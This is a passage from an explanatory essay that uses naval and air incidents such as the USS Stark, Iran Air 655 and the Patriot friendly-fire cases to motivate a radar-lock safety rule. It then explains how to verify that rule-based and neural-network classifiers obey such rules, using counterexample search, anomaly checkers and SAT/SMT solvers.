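The crew had many reasons to think the aircraft was harmless. Iraqi aircraft had flown about 330 such missions in the previous nine months, and they passed over American warships every day. The airborne radar crews who tracked them called them "strike support" rather than hostile. At 21:03 a petty officer asked permission to warn the pilot by radio, and the officer in charge of the ship's defence answered "No, wait". The U.S. Navy found that this officer gave little or no credence to the possibility of an attack, and that others on the watch were preparing to collect data for a routine report. The lock rule guards against this error because it requires the label "hostile" however familiar the aircraft seems.

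The Stark incident also shows that "has a radar lock" needs a more precise definition. The first lock, if it happened, ended after a few seconds. A classifier that used only current data would have labelled the Mirage hostile for those seconds and could then have returned to its earlier label almost five minutes before the launch. The rule needs to specify how long the "hostile" label must last after a lock ends. It also needs a minimum lock duration, so that a stray pulse does not count, but a minimum of ten seconds would probably have excluded both locks on the Stark.

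The engineer also could not safely wait for a lock from the missile itself. Rear Admiral Harold Bernsen, who commanded American naval forces in the Gulf, said soon afterwards that the two missiles had not emitted the lock-on signals typical of Exocets. His remarks appear in a White House news summary published online by the Reagan Library (2025). If he was right, only the aircraft's radar could have given the warning.

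### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. The airliner was flying slowly and climbing in a civilian air corridor. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, the crew misinterpreted data from the ship's Aegis defence system and concluded that the aircraft was descending at a fighter's speed. The captain fired two missiles when the airliner was 9 miles away.

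Flight 655 was an airliner with no fire-control radar, so the lock rule did not apply and would have allowed any label. The rule does not imply that an aircraft without a lock is harmless. Adding that inference would have saved Flight 655, but it would also label every attacker harmless until the attacker locked on. In the Pentagon's version of the Stark incident, the lock came too late to prevent the launch.

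The airliner rule is more relevant here, because Flight 655 was in a corridor, was not fast and had no lock. Whether the rule would have helped depends on where the classifier got its speeds. If it had read them from Aegis, it could not have labeled the aircraft "hostile" without breaking the rule. If the crew had typed in the speed they believed they saw, the aircraft would have counted as fast and the rule would have allowed the label.

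The frigate Sides was also watching the flight. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* recounts that her captain, David Carlson, had been told the aircraft was an F-14 fighter. He tried radio warnings and then had the ship's missile radar pointed at it. A military pilot with a warning receiver would probably have reacted, but the airliner did not. Carlson was using the radar to test whether the aircraft was military and had not decided to fire. The U.S. Naval Institute, criticizing the Stark, similarly argues that her crew should have locked their own fire-control radar onto the Mirage because the pilot could not have ignored it. Navies therefore sometimes lock onto an aircraft as a warning or a test, and a pilot applying the lock rule would label them hostile.

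The attack on the Stark may also have influenced what happened on the Vincennes. President Reagan had given warship commanders in the Gulf new orders, which a headline in the Reagan Library's news summary described as "Shoot First, 'Ask Questions Later'". In his endorsement of the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff cited the attack on the Stark as part of the context for the shooting.

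Glenn Brindel, who had commanded the Stark, said the attack on his ship had probably contributed to the Vincennes captain's decision. In the same interview, reprinted in Time's *Those Who Cannot Remember the Past…* (2012), he said that an American warship had nearly shot down an Iranian 747 in about 1985, and that senior officials had urged commanders to show extreme restraint ever since. Navy officials could not immediately confirm that story, and Brindel had his own conduct to defend. Still, a rule written just after a disaster is likely to be aimed at that disaster, so an engineer should test whether it leads to either kind of error, failing to fire on an attacker or firing on a harmless aircraft.

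### The F-16 and the Patriot battery, 2003

On 24 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American F-16 was flying about 30 miles south of Najaf when the radar of an American Patriot missile battery locked onto it. The pilot fired a missile that homes on radar signals and damaged the battery's radar. Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* attributes this account to U.S. Central Command, which reported no American casualties.

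The lock was real, and the rule would have required the pilot to label an American battery hostile. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, the battery was preparing to fire a missile, and the pilot averted disaster by firing first. The label was false if "hostile" means belonging to the enemy, but it may well have been true if the word means about to attack.

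The pilot had good reason to fear an attack. The day before, another Patriot battery had shot down a British Tornado and killed its crew of two. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command blamed a failure in the aircraft's IFF equipment and found that the battery's crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. About a week and a half later, a Patriot shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

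Most of the Patriots' locks on friendly aircraft ended without a shot. In a passage reprinted in Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*, the analyst Benjamin Lambeth reported that more than a few allied aircrews had to drop chaff, manoeuvre hard and call the airborne radar controllers to get a Patriot to break its lock. These incidents are less famous than the one near Najaf, but they are better evidence of how often a lock comes from one's own side.

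The same signal had a different meaning in the no-fly zone over southern Iraq during the 1990s. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Jet Fires After Iraqi Radar Locks Onto It* reported, citing a Pentagon statement, that an American F-4G fired on an Iraqi anti-aircraft site after the site's radar locked onto the jet. Another Iraqi missile site apparently fired at two other American jets later. "Hostile" was the right label in either sense, but the F-4G's crew had the advantage of knowing whose site it was.

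### Disputed locks near Japan, 2018 and 2025

On 20 December 2018 a Japanese P-1 patrol aircraft flew near a South Korean destroyer off Japan's Noto Peninsula. Japan's defence ministry said the destroyer had directed its fire-control radar at the aircraft several times, and later published what it said was the radar signal converted to sound. South Korea's defence ministry said the destroyer had been helping a North Korean fishing boat in distress and had not used its tracking radar on the aircraft, which it accused of flying dangerously low. It also rejected the recording as a mechanical noise of unclear origin.

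If Japan was right about the lock, the rule would have required the aircraft's crew to label the destroyer hostile, although Japan and South Korea are both American allies and no attack followed. If South Korea was right, the rule did not apply. The two governments never agreed on the facts, but in June 2024 their defence ministers set the dispute aside and agreed on measures to prevent another one.

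In a more recent case, it is also unclear exactly what the radar was doing. Japan reported that fighters from the Chinese aircraft carrier Liaoning intermittently directed radar at Japanese F-15s southeast of Okinawa twice on 6 December 2025, the second time for about half an hour. Japan's defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, said this was dangerous and went beyond what safe flight required. The Chinese government replied that carrier fighters normally switch on their search radar in training and that the Japanese aircraft had been harassing an exercise China had announced beforehand.

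"Intermittently" could describe a search radar that repeatedly sweeps past its target, or a radar that repeatedly locks on and releases. Japan's public description does not specify which one happened, so an engineer cannot tell whether the lock rule applied. The Japanese pilots may have learned more from their own receivers. The Chinese fighters did not fire, and if they did lock on, the rule would have required labeling them "hostile" even though they were perhaps only trying to intimidate.

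The table sets out how the rule would have applied in each incident.

| Incident | Lock reported? | Was it real? | Who was locking? | The rule's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USS Stark, 1987 | Yes, twice in some accounts | Yes, though the time of the first is disputed | Iraqi fighter | Hostile, between seven minutes and about one minute before the first hit |
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | No | No lock on the Vincennes | Nobody | None, any label allowed |
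| F-4G over Iraq, 1990s | Yes | Yes, according to the Pentagon | Iraqi missile site | Hostile |
| F-16 near Najaf, 2003 | Yes | Yes | American Patriot battery | Hostile |
| Japanese P-1, 2018 | Yes, by Japan | Disputed | South Korean destroyer, if anyone | Hostile if Japan is right, otherwise none |
| Japanese F-15s, 2025 | Japan reported intermittent radar | Disputed | Chinese carrier fighters, if it was a lock | Hostile if it was a lock, otherwise none |

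A success rate calculated from this table would be misleading, because these incidents became known when somebody fired or a government protested, and newspapers rarely report locks that end without either. To estimate how often a lock comes before an attack, the engineer would need the warning receivers' records from ordinary patrols, including all the locks that no attack followed. Navies presumably keep some of these records secret. Even without them, the incidents can disprove a general claim. The Patriot near Najaf alone disproves the claim that whoever locks onto you belongs to the enemy.

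### Hostile intent and permission to fire

The lock rule can still hold despite that disproof if "hostile" describes a danger rather than an allegiance. Public rules of engagement, the orders that tell forces when they may use force, use the word in nearly this sense. The unclassified part of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2005 Standing Rules of Engagement defines a hostile act as an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other people and property they have been told to protect. It defines hostile intent as the threat of imminent use of force against any of these. Neither definition depends on the attacker's nationality.

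Under these definitions, the Mirage committed a hostile act when it fired at 21:07. A lock is not itself a use of force, so any earlier lock could only be evidence of hostile intent. Under the American rules, commanders are to judge whether an attack is imminent from all the facts and circumstances known at the time, whereas the lock rule makes a single fact decisive. The lock rule would therefore conflict with the American rules if it were an order to fire, but not necessarily if it only set a label on a screen, because the commander could still weigh everything else before deciding what to do.

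The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea gives another reason to keep the two decisions separate. Naval chiefs from around the Pacific, including those of the United States, China, Japan and South Korea, adopted this voluntary code in 2014. It advises commanders to avoid simulating attacks by aiming guns, missiles or fire-control radars at ships or aircraft. Its drafters evidently expected some commanders to aim such radars without meaning to attack, or they would not have discouraged it. But they grouped the act with aiming a gun, and a crew would be foolish to classify someone aiming a gun at them as neutral.

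The Stark's orders in 1987 already required graduated action between suspicion and shooting, though they also included the line "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack". A crew first had to ask an unidentified aircraft for its identity and intentions. If the aircraft kept closing without a satisfactory answer, the crew had to warn it that it might face defensive measures. If the radio had no effect, they had to get the pilot's attention another way.

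The American destroyer Coontz had shown how this could work three days before the attack, when an Iraqi Mirage came within 39 miles of her, as the U.S. Naval Institute recounts. Her crew radioed for identification, turned the ship so that her weapons could aim at the plane, loaded a missile onto its launcher and armed the chaff. The pilot never turned towards the ship, and nobody fired.

Labeling the aircraft "hostile" could have started the same steps on the Stark without giving anyone permission to shoot. It could also have brought the captain to the control room. He had gone to his cabin before the attack, and nobody told him that the ship had detected the aircraft on radar or picked up its radar signals.

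Connecting the label directly to a weapon would have been much riskier. The Stark carried a Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that can shoot down missiles by itself. Brindel said he normally kept it in manual mode because in automatic mode it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*. Under a strict lock rule, a weapon connected to the label could have started a battle between two American allies over a disputed radar signal near Japan.

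Requiring a human decision between the label and the weapon is only a partial remedy. The crew of the Vincennes had that safeguard, and Carlson, on another ship, had received the same wrong identification. A wrong label can spread and influence how people interpret later evidence. Separating the label from permission to fire leaves time for somebody to notice a mistake, but the crew have to look for one.

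### Strict rule or exceptions

The best argument for a strict rule is that most of the exceptions that would have seemed sensible in May 1987 would have covered the aircraft that attacked the Stark. An engineer might have exempted aircraft from countries at peace with the United States, or Iraqi aircraft on their usual missions. Even an exception for locks from beyond the attacker's range would have failed, because it would have discarded the early lock at 21:02, the only one that could have given the crew several minutes to prepare. The Mirage was 43 nautical miles away and closing at 21:03, so it was even farther away a minute earlier, and the Exocet's nominal range was 38 nautical miles.

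A strict rule is also easier to apply and harder to abuse. The receiver directly detects whether the rule's condition is met, whereas an exception for training flights requires the classifier to know who is training. Every exception gives attackers a way to avoid the label, such as claiming to be on an exercise or keeping to a familiar route until they fire.

A strict rule produces a wrong or misleading label whenever somebody locks on without hostile intent. If the label authorises fire, the mistake may kill a friendly crew. If it only starts defensive preparations, the mistake mostly leads to wasted effort, some diplomatic trouble and a gradual loss of trust in the label. Locking on in return can also make matters worse, because the other side's lock rule may require them to label the ship hostile too, and they may then fire. Near Najaf, a pilot fired on a Patriot battery after its radar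 locked on to his aircraft. Turning the ship, arming the chaff and calling on the radio do not create that danger.

The best-justified exception is the one for an IFF reply. It spares friendly pilots and removes the conflict with the IFF rule. But it probably would not have changed any verdict in the table, because the Iraqi pilot had no reason to carry American codes, and a Patriot battery interrogates aircraft but does not normally answer interrogations. The incidents therefore give little evidence for or against this exception. The Tornado incident does show that friendly IFF equipment can fail, and the exception gives no protection when that happens.

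An exception for units known to be friendly would have corrected the F-16 pilot's label as to whose battery it was, but it might also have led to his death. The American battery was preparing to fire, and a display that showed only "friend" would have hidden that more urgent fact. The pilot needed to know both whose radar it was and what it was doing, and a single label from a list of four cannot convey both.

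The weak lock rule, which forbids only "friend" and "neutral", avoids this false reassurance. It would have allowed "unknown" for the Patriot, the South Korean destroyer and the Chinese fighters, which seems a fair description of what the defenders knew about each one's intentions. But an "unknown" label did not alarm the crew of the Stark. At about 21:01 a petty officer entered an "Air Unknown" symbol for the approaching aircraft, and two minutes later the officer in charge still told him to wait. The symbol may have had little effect because the crew believed they knew whose aircraft it was.

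On this evidence, the ship's engineer should probably keep the lock rule without exceptions, provided that "hostile" means "treat as an imminent danger" and the label starts only steps the crew can reverse. If the navy connects the label to a weapon, the case for a strict rule no longer holds, and the engineer would have to choose between exceptions that an attacker can exploit and a rule that can cause the ship to fire on a friend.

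## Proving that a rule-based classifier obeys the rule

Real incidents can help an engineer decide which lock rule to adopt, but they don't show whether the ship's classifier obeys it. The classifier has its own if-then rules, which experts may have dictated for different purposes. To check the classifier, the engineer searches for a counterexample, a permitted input on which the classifier breaks the lock rule. If the search covers every permitted input and finds no counterexample, the engineer has proved that the classifier complies.

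Rushby conceded that only a small class of knowledge-based systems could be proved fully correct. He didn't see this as a serious drawback, because proof takes a lot of work even for ordinary software, and engineers had begun to reserve it for critical properties such as security and safety.

### Searching for a counterexample

Suppose the classifier uses the four yes-or-no inputs from the earlier example (lock, IFF reply, corridor and fast) and consists of five rules:

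1. If the aircraft has a lock on the ship, it is a threat.
2. If it is a threat and is outside a corridor, it is hostile.
3. If it is slow and inside a corridor, it is neutral.
4. If it has given an IFF reply, it is a friend.
5. If no other rule supplies a label, it is unknown.

Each rule sounds reasonable. An officer who was tired of false alarms about airliners might well have suggested the second.

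The engineer first translates the rules into logic, where ⇔ means "exactly when", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not":

- threat ⇔ lock
- hostile ⇔ threat ∧ ¬corridor
- neutral ⇔ corridor ∧ ¬fast
- friend ⇔ reply
- unknown ⇔ ¬hostile ∧ ¬neutral ∧ ¬friend

The classifier outputs one of the labels whose line is true. If several lines are true, the engineer leaves the choice open for now. The engineer then adds the negation of the lock rule, "lock is true and the output is not hostile", and checks whether any values of the four inputs satisfy all these statements. Any such values are a counterexample to the rule.

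In this search, lock is true, so threat is true. If the aircraft were outside a corridor, the second rule would make it hostile, so a counterexample must place it inside one. If it is also slow and gives no reply, its only label is "neutral". The classifier would therefore show the crew a neutral label for an aircraft that was aiming a weapon at them. To find the other counterexamples, the engineer adds a statement that excludes this one and searches again, repeating this until the search finds no more.

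The table shows all eight inputs with a lock. Its last column anticipates a repair that comes next.

| IFF reply | In corridor | Fast | Labels from the five rules | Lock rule | Labels after adding "lock implies hostile" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | hostile | obeyed | hostile |
| No | No | Yes | hostile | obeyed | hostile |
| No | Yes | No | neutral | broken | hostile, neutral |
| No | Yes | Yes | unknown | broken | hostile |
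| Yes | No | No | hostile, friend | depends on priority | hostile, friend |
| Yes | No | Yes | hostile, friend | depends on priority | hostile, friend |
| Yes | Yes | No | neutral, friend | broken | hostile, neutral, friend |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | friend | broken | hostile, friend |

The classifier obeys the lock rule on two inputs and breaks it on four, whichever label it prioritizes. On the other two inputs, the rules produce both "hostile" and "friend", so compliance depends on which label it prioritizes.

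*Proving Properties of Rule-Based Systems* (Waldinger and Stickel, 1992) sets up such checks in a similar way. It encodes the rules as axioms, adds a description of how the rule language operates, and gives a theorem prover each property as a conjecture. The description of the rule language is essential because a check without it can miss violations. Suppose an engineer leaves it out, writes the rules as plain implications such as "if there is a reply, the label is friend", and adds that every aircraft has exactly one label. An aircraft outside a corridor with both a lock and a reply would then need two labels, so the search skips it as impossible, although the real classifier would still give it a label. This encoding skips three of the eight inputs, including one on which both available labels break the rule.

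### Adding the lock rule to the knowledge base

The obvious fix is to add a sixth rule, "if the aircraft has a lock, it is hostile". Deleting the corridor condition from the second rule would have the same effect. When the engineer repeats the search, "hostile" is among the conclusions for all eight inputs, but the only conclusion for just three. For the other five, another rule gives a different label, which the classifier may output instead.

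Including the lock rule in the knowledge base is not enough, because other expert advice there can override it, and the partial safety rule applies to the label that finally reaches the crew. Rushby repeats a claim, without vouching for it, that British ships in the Falklands War did not classify incoming Exocet missiles as hostile because their radar signature identified them as French, and France was an ally. If that is true, a rule about the missiles' origin overrode the evidence that they were attacking.

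The engineer's second repair gives "hostile" priority over every other label. The next search finds no counterexample, so the classifier now obeys the original lock rule. But it breaks the IFF rule on the four inputs that have both a lock and a reply, where the two rules conflict regardless of the priorities.

The engineer can repeat the process for the restricted lock rule, which applies only to aircraft without a reply, the first four rows of the table. The original five rules obey it on two of these rows and break it on the other two, where the aircraft is inside a corridor. After the engineer adds the sixth rule, three rows comply, and the fourth, the slow aircraft in a corridor, complies only if "hostile" takes priority over "neutral". With the priority order friend, hostile, neutral, unknown, all four inputs get "hostile". Every aircraft with a reply gets "friend", as the IFF rule allows,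 and no aircraft without a lock gets "hostile", so the airliner rule also holds.

Putting "hostile" first would also have satisfied the restricted lock rule, but it would have broken the IFF rule on four inputs. After each repair the engineer has to recheck every safety rule, including those that held before.

### Certainty factors

Some knowledge-based systems weigh their conclusions numerically instead of ranking them. The best-known method comes from MYCIN, a medical program that Stanford researchers developed in the 1970s to diagnose bacterial infections. Each of its rules adds a certainty factor between −1 and +1 for or against a conclusion. When a positive factor x meets a negative factor y, a common version of the formula combines them as:

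(x + y) / (1 − the smaller of |x| and |y|)

Suppose the ship's knowledge base includes the lock rule with a factor of +0.9 for "hostile", and other evidence contributes −0.8. The combined factor is (0.9 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8) = 0.5. If the classifier reports "hostile" only at 0.6 or above, the aircraft gets another label, which violates the lock rule even though the rule fired.

The −0.8 can come from two rules that don't look dangerous individually. When two factors have the same sign, their combined size is the first plus the second times one minus the first, so −0.5 for an IFF reply and −0.6 for being in a corridor give −(0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = −0.8. Neither factor alone could have overruled the lock, so an expert who reviewed the rules one at a time would probably approve all three.

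If the lock's factor is +0.9, any opposing total stronger than −0.75 takes the result below 0.6. Raising the factor to +1 keeps the conclusion at 1 against any opposition short of −1, but only if the system is certain of the lock, because MYCIN multiplies a rule's factor by the certainty of its condition. If the warning receiver reports the lock with certainty 0.95, the conclusion starts at 0.95, and opposing evidence of −0.9 brings it down to 0.5.

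Rushby reports that MYCIN's developers varied its certainty factors and found that the exact values made little difference. That is reassuring about MYCIN's general performance, but a safety rule can depend on small changes near the threshold. Opposing evidence of −0.74 leaves the ship's classifier at about 0.62, and −0.76 leaves it at about 0.58. To search for a counterexample, a verifier therefore has to include the arithmetic and check whether any permitted evidence brings a locked aircraft below 0.6.

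### What anomaly checkers find

In the 1980s, developers of knowledge-based systems mostly used anomaly checkers, programs that look for suspicious patterns in a rule base without being told what the system must never do. Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh (1992) compared five of these checkers in *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems*, leaving out rule bases that use certainty factors. They stress that an anomaly is only a symptom of a possible error. A redundant rule, for example, may be a harmless shortcut, or it may be missing a condition that someone forgot to type.

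CHECK, which Lockheed developed in the mid-1980s, compares rules in pairs. It reports duplicate rules, rules with the same conditions but contradictory conclusions, and rules that a more general rule makes unnecessary. It also reports chains of rules that loop back to their own conditions, input values that no rule mentions, and conclusions that are neither a final answer nor a condition of another rule. It would find no conflict in the ship's original five rules, because the rules for "hostile" and "friend" have different conditions. It might report that no rule mentions fast aircraft, which would at least prompt someone to check.

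Rushby shows the limits of comparing pairs with a set of five rules. Four of them produce the contradiction:

- If P or Q, then A.
- If Q or R, then B.
- If A, then D.
- If B, then not D.

CHECK finds no fault in any pair of these rules, but together they contradict each other on five of the eight combinations of P, Q and R. If Q is true, or if P and R are both true, the first two rules give both A and B, and the next two then give both D and not D. The fifth rule draws a further conclusion from A and B together and doesn't contribute to the contradiction.

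Bellman and Walter's test, as Rushby explains it, catches such cases. It collects all the conditions that lead to D, here "P or Q", and all those that lead to not D, here "Q or R", then checks whether both can hold at once. KB-Reducer, a program from AT&T Bell Laboratories, also follows chains of rules back to the inputs. For the ship, it would find that a lock outside a corridor leads to "hostile", that a reply leads to "friend", and that an aircraft can meet both conditions. If its user had declared the labels incompatible, it would report the two inputs that depend on priority. It would also report that a slow aircraft in a corridor with a reply is both neutral and a friend.

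That still exposes only three of the six locked inputs that break or might break the lock rule. The classifier gives each of the other three a single wrong label without contradicting itself. Without the fifth rule, a checker that looks for missing rules would have found one of these, the fast aircraft in a corridor with no reply. But the fifth rule assigns "unknown" to every input that no other rule covers, so the checker finds no gap.

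EVA, a later Lockheed system, comes closer to checking a safety rule. Its user can declare any set of facts incompatible, and a theorem prover works backwards from those facts to find the inputs that would produce them together. If the user declares a lock incompatible with "friend" and with "neutral", EVA in effect checks the weak lock rule. Preece and colleagues complain that its developers had published only toy examples of these checks, so nobody could tell whether the method worked on large knowledge bases.

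Anomaly checks are still worth running. Rushby describes two programs by Pearce for diagnosing faults in a satellite's power supply. The first had 110 handwritten rules. A checker found seven problems in them, and the program correctly diagnosed 10 of 14 simulated faults. Pearce generated the second program's 75 rules mechanically from a model of the power supply. They triggered no warnings, and the program diagnosed all 14 faults. Fourteen cases is a small sample, and the second program may have done better because of the model behind it. Rushby argues much the same, saying that checkers deal with the symptoms of unreliable rule bases and that engineers should examine the underlying model instead.

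### Firing order

The ship's engineer made the classifier comply by setting priorities among labels, but a rule-based program may not apply those priorities as the engineer expects. Rushby and Crow found this when they examined the 104 rules of the fault-diagnosis prototype for the astronaut's manoeuvring unit. The prototype was written in CLIPS, a language whose rules add facts to a working memory and remove them. When several rules are ready to fire, CLIPS generally fires the one with the highest priority number first and breaks ties in favour of the rule made ready by the newest fact. If the same new fact makes several rules of equal priority ready, the manual does not guarantee any order.

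In practice, the software version Rushby and Crow used seemed to favour whichever rule came first in the file. They simulated a control unit that was faulty in both its normal and backup modes. With the testing rules ahead of the recovery rules, the program flagged the unit as suspect, tested it and found it bad. With the order reversed, the faulty unit was "never tested and declared ok". The program assumed a unit was good if no testing rule reported a fault, so it treated an untested unit as if it had passed.

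Repeated testing might not reveal this weakness, because the program would behave identically until somebody rearranged the file or installed a new version of CLIPS. Rushby had earlier proposed giving inference engines a test mode that explores every successful sequence of rules. Systems then lacked one, so he suggested repeating each test under every available method of choosing between rules.

A proof can avoid the problem by showing that a property holds whichever ready rule fires first. Rushby and Crow call this weak verification. They add that a programmer can sometimes replace priorities with extra conditions. On the ship, "hostile" could require a lock and no reply, and "neutral" could require a slow aircraft in a corridor, with no lock and no reply. "Friend" would require a reply, and "unknown" would explicitly cover the three remaining inputs. Exactly one of these rules applies to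 each of the 16 inputs, so their order cannot change the label.

The engineer has to write these conditions in terms of the inputs. Suppose the rule for "neutral" required "not a threat" instead of "no lock". In CLIPS, a negative condition holds when the working memory does not contain the fact. Until the first rule adds "threat", an aircraft with a lock counts as not a threat, so the rule for "neutral" may fire too early.

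Rushby and Crow also looked for an automatic test of whether every firing order gives the same result. They tried to adapt a standard method that compares rules with overlapping conditions, but failed because of negative conditions and priorities. In one of their examples, A may turn into B or into C, B turns into D, and C turns into D unless E is present. Starting from A alone, every order ends in D. If E is also present, one order ends in D and the other stops at C. The method misses this because E appears in neither of the overlapping rules. Even a successful test would not have shown that a classifier was safe, because a classifier can reach the same wrong label in every order.

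### Classifiers that change over time

The attack on the Stark suggested that a "hostile" label should last for some time after a lock ends. A classifier that does this needs memory, so the engineer has to consider sequences of events as well as single inputs. The usual method is to find an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every rule preserves, so it stays true however long the program runs.

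Rushby demonstrates the method on a toy expert system that packs groceries. A bag breaks at 30 pounds and counts as full when it holds 6 large items, 12 medium ones or 24 small ones. Large items weigh up to 4 pounds each, and the others up to 2. An empty bag is safe. The rule for large items adds them only to bags that are empty or hold large items, so such a bag never exceeds 6 × 4 = 24 pounds. The same argument limits a bag of medium items to 12 × 2 = 24 pounds. The rule for small items, however, may add a fifteenth 2-pound item to a bag that already holds 28 pounds, which breaks the bag. Testing every possible order of up to 100 items would take about 7.8 × 10⁷⁷ tests.

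Invariants can also describe the classifier's internal state. Rushby suggests requiring that no radar track be classified as both a ship and a plane, even briefly. Rushby and Crow add transition properties, which compare the memory before and after each step. The ship's engineer could use one to forbid any step from removing a "hostile" label until a set time has passed since the last lock.

The lock rule is harder to state as an invariant. If an aircraft labelled "neutral" locks on, its label is wrong from the moment the receiver reports the lock until the rules have fired. The requirement has to allow for this delay and limit it.

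In *A Formal Approach to Validation and Verification for Knowledge-Based Control Systems*, Castore proposed a logic that could express such limits. He worked at Honeywell on programs that choose between control modes, for example in aircraft. He argued that testing was a poor way to check these programs because the same input in the same state might not always produce the same output. He proposed instead to represent all the decisions a program could make as a graph and to reason about every path through it, including the infinitely many possible sequences. The logic has operators for "on all paths", "on some path" and "at the next step".

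For the ship, the engineer could require that on every path, the label becomes "hostile" within two steps whenever a lock appears. One step would be too strict for the original rules, which must first derive that the aircraft is a threat. Requiring only that the label eventually become "hostile" would be too weak, since the missile might arrive first.

Castore outlined the method without applying it to a working system, and Rushby remarked that he gave no details. Castore also admitted that it had no way to adjust the rigour of the checks to how critical each part of a system was. (His paper uses "verification" and "validation" the opposite way round from the usage here.)

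### Partial specifications and failed proofs

A fuller description of what the system should do makes more checks possible. Meseguer and Preece distinguish two kinds of specification in *Assessing the Role of Formal Specifications in Verification and Validation*. A "black box" specification relates inputs to outputs, as the lock rule does. A "glass box" specification also describes how the system should reach its answer, so an engineer can check parts of the program separately. Developers would normally begin with an informal model that the experts can read, and gradually make it precise.

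When a complete specification is impossible or too costly, Meseguer and Preece discuss using "mini-models", independent formal descriptions of particular aspects of a system. Developers cannot derive the whole program from a few mini-models, as they might from a complete specification, so they have to write it separately and then check it. Meseguer and Preece expect testing to still be necessary with a complete specification, because people make mistakes when they translate it into a program by hand.

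A failed proof can show the engineer what the specification left out. The Karlsruhe Interactive Verifier, a proof tool for conventional software, exposed such a gap in a diagnostic method called hill-climbing, which starts with one possible explanation and moves to the best neighbouring one until no neighbour is better. The method's users assumed that it would find the best explanation of all as long as every other explanation had a better neighbour. The proof failed because the better neighbour might not be among the explanations that the program had received. Adding the requirement that it be among them completed the assumption.

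On the ship, the first search for counterexamples to the restricted lock rule shows that the original five rules obey it only if no aircraft ever locks on from inside a corridor without replying. The officer who suggested the corridor condition may have assumed this without saying so. The engineer can now ask other officers about the assumption, which they would probably reject because an attacker could choose to fly down a corridor.

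Waldinger and Stickel recommend building a specification gradually in this way, by trying to prove a series of conjectures.

### How the search grows

Each additional yes-or-no input doubles the number of combinations. A computer could check every row of the ship's fuller table almost instantly. But if the table covered five successive moments, a program that checked a million rows a second would need about 20 million years to finish.

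KB-Reducer, an early checker, may have to consider each input as true, false or irrelevant, which makes up to 3ⁿ combinations for n inputs. According to Preece and colleagues, it took ten hours to check one knowledge base of 570 rules, although it generated only 35,000 combinations. KB-Reducer's author argued that the worst case would be rare, because somebody would have to write rules that distinguished all the combinations.

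Preece and colleagues' program COVER saves time in its search for missing rules by combining only inputs that the existing rules relate to each other. For a base of 162 rules with 16 inputs of six values each, it generated 168,000 of the 6¹⁶ (about 2.8 × 10¹²) possible combinations. This shortcut is sensible for finding plausible omissions but would be dangerous in a search for counterexamples. None of the ship's original rules relates a lock to a reply, so the search might never try the two together and would then miss the conflict they produce between "hostile" and "friend".

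Engineers today would normally use a SAT solver, which handles formulas of yes-or-no variables, or an SMT solver such as Z3, which also handles numbers and other kinds of data. These programs avoid listing every row. A SAT solver typically tries a value for one variable, works out what follows, and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. It also records the combination of choices that caused the contradiction so that it never has to try that combination again.

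The saving can be enormous. Sixteen yes-or-no variables can encode one moment of the ship's fuller table, so five moments need 80. Suppose the repaired rules use only the latest moment to decide whether an aircraft with a lock and no reply is hostile. The solver assumes a lock, no reply and a label other than "hostile", which immediately contradicts the rules. This covers every relevant row without trying any values for speed, height, heading or the four earlier moments.

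Numerical inputs need not be divided into bands either. Rushby checked an example where one set of rules covered speeds below 6 knots, speeds above 6 and up to 20, and speeds above 20. He used a theorem prover to check that the rules covered every case, and the proof failed because no rule applied at exactly 6. When he changed "below 6" to "6 or below", the prover completed the proof in a couple of seconds. Tests at random speeds could easily miss a gap one knot wide.

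No known method is fast on every formula, and certainty factors can make the arithmetic difficult, especially when a formula multiplies unknowns. If the solver runs out of time, the engineer still doesn't know whether the classifier complies. After reporting that no counterexample exists, many solvers can also write out a proof for a smaller, simpler program to check, which protects against errors in the solver.

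That second program cannot detect mistakes in the engineer's translation of the rules. The engineer can look for them by running every counterexample through the real classifier. If the solver predicts "neutral" and the classifier outputs "hostile", the translation is wrong. When the solver finds no counterexample, the engineer can compare the translation with the classifier on a large sample of inputs, or on all 16 in the small example. The engineer can also delete the rule "lock implies hostile" from the translation and search again. If the solver still finds no counterexample, something else in the translation is probably ruling out the aircraft that the rule covers.

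## Checking a classifier learned from data

The engineer could read the ship's five rules and trace a wrong label to the corridor condition behind it. A designer today might well train a neural network on recorded tracks instead, which has no such rules to read. A network consists of layers of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes the total through an activation function. The widely used rectified linear unit (ReLU) leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative total with zero. The last layer produces one score for each label, and the classifier outputs the label with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights until the labels mostly match those in a set of examples.

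### The lock rule as a region of inputs

Suppose the network receives the lock as a named input, 1 for a lock and 0 for none. The lock rule then applies to the region of inputs where the lock is 1 and every other input can take any permitted value. Everywhere in that region, "hostile" must score higher than "friend", "neutral" and "unknown". A counterexample is a point in the region where another label scores at least as high as "hostile". The engineer can run three searches, one for each of the other labels.

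The other versions of the rule translate in the same way. The restricted lock rule has a smaller region, because the IFF reply must also be 0. The weak lock rule keeps the whole region but only requires the top score to belong to "hostile" or "unknown". If the warning receiver reports a confidence value for a lock, the region must include every value that counts as a lock, say 0.9 and above. A proof for a value of exactly 1 would not cover an aircraft whose lock the receiver reports at 0.95.

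Speed, height and heading can now take any value within a range, so the region contains infinitely many points, which no program can list. Counterexamples are also less informative than before, because a wrong label can't be traced to a single weight in the network. The engineer usually has to retrain the network, which may change all the weights, and then check every safety rule again.

### A network with two hidden units

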